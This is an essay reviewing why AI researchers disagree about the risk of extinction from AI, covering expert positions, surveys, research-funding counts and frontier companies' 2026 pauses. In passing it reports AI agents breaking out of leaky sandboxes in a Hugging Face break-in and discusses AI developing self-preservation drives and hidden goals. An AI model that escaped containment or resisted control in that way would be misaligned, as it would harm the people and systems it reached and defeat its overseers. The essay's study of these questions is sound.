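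The result about scaling makes researchers' impressions weak evidence about what the field believes, though it doesn't show that they misjudge one another's fear of extinction in the same way. This applies equally to Oren Etzioni's remark in 2017 that worry about superintelligence was a fringe argument among AI scientists and to Jacob Coxon's claim that many senior researchers are more afraid than they admit.

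## What explains the spread from dismissal to alarm?

In the 2024 ESPAI survey, a quarter of respondents put the chance of human extinction or a similar outcome at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. These estimates don't show the respondents' reasoning, but some well-known researchers have explained theirs in public. Four of their positions cover most of the range.

### Four positions

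Yann LeCun, who left Meta and founded AMI Labs, isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as Forlini reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). He blames OpenAI for the Hugging Face break-in. He thinks its agents did what OpenAI had asked of them, and that the sandboxes (sealed-off systems for testing software) that should have contained them were leaky and badly designed.

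LeCun's deeper reasons are about how AI works. He thinks that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, won't lead to human-level AI, because they learn mostly from text and lack a good model of the physical world. He also sees no reason why an intelligent machine would want power. Evolution gave some social animals a drive to dominate, but engineers don't have to build one into a machine. He expects them to give future systems guardrails and improve these by trial and error, much as they made jet engines safe only after inventing them. The French site Developpez.com contrasts this engineer's optimism with Dario Amodei's caution in *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*. LeCun does fear that a few companies will control the AI through which everyone gets information, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

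Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society, but slowly enough for people to manage the change. They distinguish inventing a technology from using it. A company can release a model in a day, while a hospital may need years to change its procedures, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Adoption tends to be slowest where errors would do the most harm, which gives people time to notice failures and fix them. They also doubt that anyone would hand great power to an AI system that badly misreads its instructions, since it would already have failed at smaller jobs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

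Narayanan and Kapoor have had to respond to fast progress in AI. An August 2026 essay listed in their *At a glance* argues, from two case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. In November they and Rishi Bommasani published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which takes seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research but doesn't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They still expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects, and they want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

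Yoshua Bengio thinks that the risk is serious and that nobody knows how large it is. Companies are building systems that plan and act by themselves, and no one has a method that guarantees these systems will do what people want. He has argued since 2023 that when experts disagree this much about a possible catastrophe, it would be reckless to bet on the optimists being right. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, found that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), so his concern is mainly about future systems.

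Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will probably die. He points out that engineers train an AI system until it behaves well rather than writing its goals, and that many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. Evolution, for example, selected people for reproducing, yet people invented contraception. A superintelligent system with slightly wrong goals could be lethal without hating anyone. Singal explains in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that pessimists often illustrate this with an imaginary machine that makes paperclips and treats people only as raw material. Yudkowsky also thinks engineers could not learn from a first failure with superintelligence, as they do in other fields, because it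 would kill everyone.

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, calls extinction the most likely outcome in Vesti.bg's *Наистина ли изкуственият интелект ще убие всички ни?*. Their colleague Aaron Scher was more careful, saying on TVW that superintelligence would go catastrophically wrong *if* humanity built it with current methods and understanding. Someone who agreed with Scher but expected governments to ban superintelligence could still give extinction a low overall probability.

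### The factual disagreements

Much of the distance between these four positions comes from different answers to three questions.

| | How soon could dangerous systems exist? | Would they have goals of their own? | Could people correct them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Not until someone invents a different kind of AI | Only if engineers built such goals in | Yes, by good design and trial and error |
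| Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani | Abilities may grow fast, but large effects depend on slow institutions | Perhaps, but how much power people give them matters more | Yes, because most failures would appear while the stakes are low |
| Bengio | Possibly within years | Plausibly, so it is safer to build AI without them | Nobody yet knows how to guarantee it |
| Yudkowsky | Unknown, possibly soon | Yes, and not the ones their makers intended | Not once a superintelligence exists |

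Differences on each question can multiply into a much larger difference in the final number. Suppose a catastrophe requires that vastly superhuman AI arrives this century, that it has harmful goals, and that people can't stop it. A researcher who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps happen, gets a 51% chance of catastrophe. One who gives each step 20% gets 0.8%. Neither is very confident about any single step, but their totals differ by a factor of 64. Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of multiplication because people who break a prediction into many steps tend to set the probability of each one too low and to forget other routes to the same result.

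The first question depends heavily on whether AI can improve itself. Sergiu Klainerman, a Princeton mathematician, doubts that it can. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), he accepts that AI systems already improve parts of the machinery through which they learn, but he compares this to biologists who can make many of the components of a living cell and still can't get them to sustain one another. He also asks what measure of error a machine could have minimised to arrive at calculus or the theory of evolution. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, didn't change his mind, because he thinks solving hard problems is different from inventing new concepts.

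In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. The report suggests that AI can greatly speed up its own development without being able to sustain it alone. It doesn't refute Klainerman, since people still direct the work. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 26.2% of published researchers thought that AI could already improve itself with little human help, while 35% thought this would take between 3 and 25 years, according to Playtech.

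Some critics also ask how software would kill people. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts about AI, told Vesti.bg that a superintelligent system could trick a scientist into making a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon who also has a doctorate in biology, thinks this underestimates the difficulty of such work, which he compares to building with Lego without instructions. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to the form of the argument. She says a scientific claim has to be one that evidence could disprove, and she compares claims that fail this test to religious arguments.

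Field's survey gives a rough indication of which questions divide researchers most. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
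| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Safety researchers and academics mostly agreed about self-preservation drives, but disagreed sharply about whether people could switch off a misbehaving system. They also disagreed more about timing than about goals. These results are only suggestive, because the averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh and so probably come from seven people.

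### Does learning about the arguments cause worry?

Field explains the disagreement differently. He found that certain answers tended to go together, and he groups them into two worldviews. In one, AI is a controllable tool, and people who think this way also tend to say that the risks are overstated, that we can turn AI off, and that we should build AGI soon. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will want to preserve itself. But correlated answers don't show that researchers fall into two camps, because the same correlations would appear if people were spread evenly from relaxed to worried. Height and shoe size are correlated, for example, even though people don't divide into a tall group and a short group.

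Many also gave answers from both worldviews. Field reports that 77% of his respondents said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% said AGI was too far away to worry about, so at least 19% agreed with both statements. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Only 47% of respondents knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, 23% knew scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) and 21% knew instrumental convergence. Those who knew scalable oversight were less likely to think we can always turn AI off (15% against 41%).

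This correlation doesn't show that learning causes worry. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who find it silly soon stop. Safety researchers also learn the terms as part of their job. About 20 to 25 respondents knew the term "scalable oversight", and the 15% of them who thought we can always turn AI off are only three or four people. If seven of those who knew the term were safety researchers, and none of the seven thought so, the figure for the rest would be a little over 20%. That is still lower than 41%, but the difference would depend on a handful of people.

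The correlations are also weak, although Field concludes that the link between familiarity and concern is strong. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. Differences in familiarity therefore account for about 5% of the differences in opinion.

People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Although 63% of respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop self-preservation drives, which is much of what the term means. More than four in ten were also unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a textbook name for something that most machine-learning researchers do every day. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning itself, so a sceptic could equally reverse Field's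 argument and say that worry comes from ignorance of how AI works.

### Who chooses to work on the danger

Some of the gap between safety researchers and others must exist because people who are already worried choose to work on safety. In February 2026, before a summit for leaders and thinkers in existential risk and AI safety, 59 attendees estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among published AI researchers in 2023. The summit question covered every cause, not just AI, so the comparison slightly overstates the summit group's worry about AI.

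Self-selection could produce a gap of this size without anyone changing their mind. The five imaginary researchers from earlier put the risk at 0, 1, 5, 20 and 60%, a mean of 17.2%. If each researcher's chance of moving into safety work were proportional to her estimate, the expected mean among those who moved would be about 47%. The summit group may also have been selected a second time, since some people in the field complained that the organisers had mostly invited those who shared a particular outlook.

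The rest of the machine-learning community is also self-selected. A student who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone may decide not to build it. The report on the Harvard event, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, makes this point about ESPAI's respondents, whose choice of career could bias their estimates downwards. We therefore can't treat either group as a neutral sample.

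Self-selection explains who is in each group, but not why they disagreed in the first place. Even at the summit, the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so expected timing accounted for about 6% of the variation. It would probably account for more in a broader group, because everyone at the summit gave AGI at least even odds of arriving by 2045.

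The Nordic poll of November 2026 found a wide range of opinion among respondents, not all of whom worked on AI risk. Svenska Dagbladet gave everyone the same definition of catastrophe and the same deadline, so differences in the question can't explain the range. Omni reports that some who thought the risk was low called the evidence for an AI catastrophe very weak. The three mathematicians who gave the highest estimates work at the same university. They may have influenced one another, or mathematicians may be more willing to follow an abstract argument to an alarming conclusion, but three people are too few to tell.

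### Employers, colleagues and money

Sceptics often attribute alarm to the social circles of alarmed people. In October 2026, Libération asked Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning now at the French research institute Inria, whether Jacob Coxon's fears were common among young researchers. Jordan said they weren't common among researchers at all (Cerf, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, 2026). He attributed them to naive young company employees in and around Silicon Valley who don't do engineering work and like to discuss science fiction. LeCun blames effective altruism, and told Forlini that its followers in AI companies suffer from "paranoia".

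Mother Jones calls the AI safety community a small world and mentions that two of its most prominent members, Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra of METR, are married to each other. When people in such a close group give similar warnings, they may not have reached their conclusions independently.

But Jordan's description doesn't fit much of the evidence. ESPAI's respondents are published researchers, mostly from outside the frontier companies, and half of those who answered in 2024 gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar. Coxon trained models for a living. Jordan makes an exception for Bengio, who he says works directly on safety. He disagrees with Geoffrey Hinton about facts, because he thinks Hinton wrongly believes that we understand how the brain works and can copy it in silicon.

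Friends and colleagues can also influence whether someone studies the question without determining what they conclude. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to worry much more about climate change than about AI. Then Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, gave up mathematical research for AI safety and asked Gowers to advise a new institute. Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he knew many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI risk than about climate change.

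Financial incentives can also favour dismissal. Engineers whose careers depend on AI have a reason to think it safe. LeCun's company works on an alternative to language models, so he benefits if investors believe language models are a dead end. This is a reason to check his arguments, but it doesn't make them wrong.

Comparing company staff with academics doesn't settle the matter either, because "industry" includes very different people. The industry respondents in Field's survey, probably 14 people, were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated. But most AI engineers don't work at frontier companies, and many frontier employees have publicly warned about where the technology is going. They may have seen something that outsiders haven't. Stephanie Chan, who signed the July 2026 statement, wrote in a comment on the *Pacing the Frontier* website that she had worked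 in AI for ten years and that its speed still surprised her every few months. Frontier employees may also have been worried before they joined, especially at Anthropic, whose founders were concerned about safety. To separate these explanations, someone would have to survey employees when they are hired and again a year or two later.

### The certainty trough

Sociologists have studied a similar pattern in other technologies. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, Donald MacKenzie of the University of Edinburgh found that confidence in the missiles depended on people's distance from the work. The engineers who built and tested guidance systems had doubts because they knew how many assumptions lay behind the official accuracy figures. Officials and officers who relied on the missiles but didn't make them were the most confident. People further away, such as supporters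 of bombers, also had doubts. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because a graph of uncertainty against distance dips at the middle group.

If AI follows this pattern, the people who train the most capable models should be less sure that the models can be controlled than the managers, engineers and academics who mostly use the finished models. Some evidence fits. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger admits that the company has no plan yet, while the people in Field's industry group, who probably worked further from the frontier, were fairly relaxed.

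Other cases don't fit MacKenzie's account well. LeCun and Jordan, who helped create modern machine learning, are among the most certain that the danger is unreal, while Yudkowsky and Soares, who don't build large models, are among the most certain that it is real. MacKenzie expected outsiders to have doubts, but Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, according to Axios.

MacKenzie's engineers doubted that their missiles would work as well as officials claimed. Worried AI researchers usually expect AI to work extremely well and doubt only that people can control it. A researcher can therefore be more confident than outsiders about what AI will be able to do, but less confident that it will be safe. A good test would measure views on capability and safety separately, and would measure how sure people are as well as how worried. ESPAI collects probabilities but doesn't measure how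 firmly people hold them, and Hinton has told CNN that his estimate of 10 to 20% is a gut feeling.

### What happens when researchers hear the arguments

In the 2016 ESPAI survey, AI Impacts asked how much people's concerns about AI came from misunderstanding AI research. Most of the 118 people who answered thought the concerns came largely from misunderstanding, and 74 described what people misunderstood. According to Grace's (2017) summary, their main objection was that AI could handle only well-specified problems and often failed at slight variations on them, so a machine that could cope with the world even as well as a rat was very far away. Grace found this plausible and tentatively concluded that general AI was further off than she had thought.

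Grace also suspected that the two sides misunderstood each other. Many researchers take it for granted that nobody should worry about something decades away, so when they meet someone who is worried, they assume that person expects dangerous AI soon and is wrong about the timing. Since then, researchers have come to expect HLMI much sooner. If they had been calm mainly because it seemed far off, their risk estimates should have risen sharply, but they rose only a little. Many probably had other reasons too, such as expecting engineers to solve the control problem along the way.

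In early 2022, Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought. Maheen Shermohammed and Gates later analysed the answers and found that about three quarters expected AGI to arrive eventually, but the group was split over whether the alignment argument was valid. Some thought that researchers would solve alignment in the normal course of making AI work, or that testing would catch problems before anyone released a dangerous system. Others said that people have conflicting goals too, and society copes.

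Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These are large effects for one conversation, but people were describing their own changes of mind to the person who had interviewed them, and a lasting effect doesn't necessarily mean more worry.

Gates and Collin Burns then paid 28 machine-learning researchers to read and rate eight introductions to AI safety. According to Field's summary, they preferred technical texts, written by and for machine-learning researchers, to philosophical ones. The favourite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, who argues that machine-learning systems often gain unexpected abilities as they grow. The least popular was a long philosophical report by Joe Carlsmith, which builds the case for existential risk step by step. The study measured which texts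 the researchers liked, and these may not be the ones that changed their minds.

Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, reached similar conclusions from more than a hundred conversations with academics, mostly while he was a student in Germany. He wrote in 2022 that most were willing to discuss the subject if he explained it calmly and connected it to technical problems they recognised, but alarming language put them off. Even those who agreed with him rarely changed what they worked on, because they needed publications and funding, and AI safety offered little of either at the time. His account is one person's impression, but it suggests incentives may affect what researchers do about a risk more than whether they believe in it.

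In a small experiment, Field had his respondents rate the statements about AI before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner and Stuart Russell. The fourth was a Wired article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing, but their opinions hardly changed, and Field found no significant difference between the texts.

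He takes this as a sign that people have robust worldviews. A simpler explanation is that the experiment could have detected only a large effect, because only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. Few people would change their view of humanity's future after reading for five minutes. One respondent objected that the text extrapolated naively from a graph, and another that it offered no evidence, so at least some read carefully and disagreed.

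The Harvard event in March 2026 gave the audience more time. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department put counterarguments and questions to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience then asked questions. Answers from before and after the event could be matched for 89 people. Their median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and their mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. How much people changed their estimates depended on how much they already knew.

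| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Before the talk, people who knew a lot about the arguments gave similar estimates to people who knew little. This is some evidence against the theory that familiarity produces worry, though everyone there had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates, after only about an hour of discussion. The fall among experts means very little because it comes from two people.

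Newcomers may have changed their views because the arguments are good, because they had not yet heard the best replies, or because they felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Kestin and Soares, who wrote up the results themselves, surveyed the audience immediately afterwards and had no comparison group that heard a sceptic instead. Most of the people who already knew the subject well didn't change their views at all, and this group is more like the researchers who disagree in public. More time might not have helped, since months of debate in a 2022 forecasting tournament did little to bring the worried and the sceptical closer together.

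## Does a more worried research community build AI more safely?

If the right level of concern is the one that leads people to build AI more safely, concern has to change what people do. Concern seems only weakly linked to behavior in individuals, since few of the researchers who discussed AI risk with Marius Hobbhahn or Vael Gates changed what they did at work. The field as a whole could still behave differently as more researchers worry, because companies and governments take advice from them.

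### When will most leading researchers agree?

In 2020 Rohin Shah, then a safety researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, tried to forecast when most leading AI researchers would share the safety community's concerns. *Amplify Rohin's prediction on AGI researchers*, Ought's announcement of a competition to improve his forecast, includes his reasons. Safer methods may require more time or money, or reduce performance, which safety researchers call the alignment tax. Shah argued that executives will accept this tax only if they believe the danger is real, and that their senior researchers influence what they believe. He added that governments also tend to defer to prestigious experts.

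Shah imagined talking to the 1,000 best-paid AI researchers in industry and the 1,000 most cited in universities. At least half of those whose work related to AGI would have to understand the main safety concerns, including instrumental convergence and reward gaming, in which a system scores well without doing what its makers wanted. They would also have to agree that people should solve at least one of these problems before building superintelligent AGI.

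His first estimate had a median of about 20 years. He expected concern to spread within one to ten years of a "warning shot", a failure striking enough to get the field's attention. After reading other people's comments, he gave a 3% chance that most leading researchers already agreed and a 40% chance that they would agree only after 2100 or never.

Nobody has run Shah's imaginary survey. The Hugging Face break-in looks like the kind of warning shot he had in mind, and it came much sooner than his median. But most of the experts in Field's survey were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, so a broad group of researchers would probably still fail the first test. The 2,000 people Shah wanted to ask may know more than the experts Field surveyed.

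Passing the second test might not change much anyway. One commenter told Shah that most AGI researchers would readily agree to fix the problems first, because they thought AGI was far enough away that people would find practical solutions in the normal course of their work. These researchers would count towards Shah's majority without doing anything differently.

### Making safety part of everyone's job

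Stuart Russell often compares AI with civil engineering, where everyone who designs bridges learns how to keep them standing, rather than leaving safety to separate specialists. He wants everyone who builds AI to learn about its dangers in the same way. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews about how to prevent an AI disaster, lists spreading a safety mindset through AI research among the most common suggestions.

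Bridges are safe because engineers follow building codes, can lose their licences, and have other people check their calculations, not because engineers feel worried. Worrying doesn't make up for ignoring the code. Russell wants similar rules for AI and has urged governments to license it as they do aviation and medicine, Prothom Alo reports.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to what engineers know. They can calculate the load a bridge will bear because their profession has studied many bridges, including ones that fell down. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for an AI system more capable than its makers, so a code written today might require everyone to follow methods that don't work.

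Dan Hendrycks, who later organised the 2023 statement on extinction, argued for winning over mainstream researchers without trying to frighten them. In comments in the Alignment Newsletter, he wrote that more than a third of machine-learning researchers should work on safety, and that the field should take safety at least as seriously as the operators of nuclear power plants do. He thought making AI safe would take many small improvements, far more than a few specialists in existential risk could produce. More researchers would also make safety methods cheaper, so companies would be more likely to use them.

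Hendrycks planned to attract these researchers with interesting problems and to reward safety work with prestige. In a paper for them, he and his colleagues had avoided the term "AGI" and only hinted at existential risk, because they expected many academics to dismiss both. He also warned the safety community not to sneer at people who worked on present-day problems. If he is right, the number of researchers working on safety could grow without the field becoming any more worried.

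### How much research is about safety?

The latest count of safety papers fits his strategy fairly well. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model read each title and abstract and sorted the papers into categories. Safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of that year's papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), even though the 2026 figures don't yet include NeurIPS.

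The 8.3% is far below Hendrycks's third, but he was talking about people, and his definition of safety included making ordinary systems reliable, which the count puts in a separate category. The definition of safety makes a large difference to such figures. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* put safety at about 2% of AI research between 2017 and 2022, several times the 2019 share in the newer count, partly because it included topics such as algorithmic fairness.

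Most of the growth has come from outside the organisations that specialise in AI safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available text did (16%). The 16% is probably an underestimate, because the search covered a fixed list of organisations and only part of each paper.

A rise in the field's average worry can't explain much of this growth. ESPAI's respondents gave only slightly higher risk estimates in 2024 than in earlier rounds. Most researchers already wanted more safety research in 2019, when hardly anyone was publishing it at these conferences. The sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT had made language models a popular research topic. Companies also want models that follow instructions, whether or not they fear extinction.

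A worried minority may have had more influence through money. Researchers thanked Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that has long treated AI as a possible threat to humanity, in 120 of the safety papers. They thanked no other philanthropic funder in more than ten. A few people with large budgets and a strong belief can therefore affect what a field studies even if the typical researcher's opinion hardly changes. But researchers might have published some of those papers without the money.

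Much of the new research is also only indirectly related to the catastrophes that worry people. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, is the largest topic, with 657 papers. There are 55 on testing models for dangerous capabilities, 34 on scheming and deception, nine on control (keeping a system safe even if it is trying to misbehave) and three on biological risks. These last four topics together make up about 4% of the safety papers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used similar methods on ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that the same four topics made up only 1.3%.

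Some of the missing work may exist elsewhere. Safety researchers publish many of their results as company reports, blog posts and papers that never go to a conference, and people who study how AI could help make a pathogen have good reason not to publish the details. Interpretability could also help people detect deception. But conferences reward neat, measurable results, so using prestige to recruit people may draw them to the problems that are easiest to publish.

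More papers don't guarantee better evidence either. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a pilot study that found no independent verification of results in any of the papers it covered. Independent checks are routine in civil engineering.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

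Critics say worry about extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics are right, a more worried field could make AI less safe for the people it already harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

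People who read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about immediate harms didn't consistently fall. In the first experiment they also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

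One result gives the critics some support. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests. The third experiment was larger and found no such effect, so the earlier result may have been due to chance.

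The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public stop caring about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about researchers and funders, who have to divide limited time and money between dangers, while a participant can simply rate both highly. Reading for a few minutes is also very different from working for years among people who talk about extinction.

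Researchers' time is limited, so more work on AI safety could mean less on AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. In Silva's count, safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 and their share stayed at roughly 5 to 7%. Safety research therefore seems to have taken its extra share mostly from other parts of machine learning. Ethics research might still have grown faster without it, and at the machine-learning and language conferences its share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025.

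Silva still argues that the rise of safety has pushed present harms aside, especially harms to Black people. None of the 2,182 safety papers in the study named Black communities in its abstract, and only 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups. The 11% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study didn't count a mention of catastrophic risk alone as a mention of harm to people. It also usually classified papers on social bias as ethics, as Silva acknowledges. To get around this, Silva looked at how 254 papers about race, whatever their category, described the harm they studied. Only three used the vocabulary of safety.

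AI safety and AI ethics research seem to be separate. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers by their keywords and found that only 9.5% used terms from both fields.

The separation also affects what companies have promised. Silva notes that most frontier companies' safety policies set limits for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. These policies show that the worries of the people who write them can determine which harms would make a company stop. They don't prove that fear of extinction displaced concern about discrimination, since the companies might otherwise have made no promises at all.

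### What frontier companies did in 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became more dangerous and it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that promise from the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 24 February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This situation is close to the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several actors tends to decide for everyone.

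Anthropic's leaders probably hadn't become less worried, since Dario Amodei had given his 25% estimate only five months earlier. They had concluded that pausing on their own wouldn't help. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the head of Google DeepMind had expressed similar doubts about slowing down without regulation. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the company's honesty but said it was basically giving up hard limits and would now rely on its own judgement that the benefits exceeded the risks.

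OpenAI did pause some of its training that summer. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. The two main reasons, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), were the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models, which it estimates adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it monitors.

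The pause was unusual for a company that had been vetting its models faster and faster, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. But it was short. Sam Altman said OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to Liu (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI began releasing Astra sixteen days after the announcement, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. Liu also reports that some readers doubted OpenAI's explanation, because outsiders can't easily distinguish a pause for safety from a training run that went badly.

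The company stopped the training after an embarrassing failure and a warning sign in its own tests, not because of general worry about AI alone. Concern could still have mattered earlier, since people who feared such capabilities had to write a policy requiring staff to look for them.

Anthropic then delayed a model without blaming any particular incident. On 30 November Amodei announced that the first stage of training for its next model would start in January rather than November. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that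 the company was also moving more than 100 people from model-building teams to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

Pressure from worried researchers may have contributed to the delay. Several well-known safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the months before, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic wasn't a safe AI company. But the company had also just raised $81 billion by selling shares, so it could better afford a delay. Nobody outside the company can tell which of these mattered most.

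Even a company that takes the danger seriously may do much less than it recommends. Amodei suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help develop its successor. Anthropic said it would try 14 days. In September, after OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slower pace and launched new models, Geoffrey Irving told Reuters that their version of pacing was "don't speed up a lot", according to The Jerusalem Post.

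These decisions are only anecdotal evidence, because they come from two companies and we can't see what either would have done with less worried staff. The evidence that concern can lead to regulation is somewhat better. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that voluntary safety policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company can't repeal those laws, though it can drop its own policy at any time.

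Worried researchers have also made coordination easier to discuss. Executives of rival companies signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI, and Amodei (2026) welcomed a new American hotline with China for reporting AI incidents in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Neither the statement nor the hotline commits any company to slow down, so they are better evidence of willingness to coordinate than of actual coordination.

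### How worry could make AI more dangerous

Three of the companies now racing to build the most powerful AI were founded by people who had worried about it early. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI his number one risk for the century in 2011. Sam Altman and Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly because they didn't want Google to build advanced AI first. Amodei and others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021.

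Amodei says Anthropic aims for a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company shows that safe practices are possible and rivals copy them. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, researchers' worry can influence even employers who don't share it, but the only evidence is his own account.

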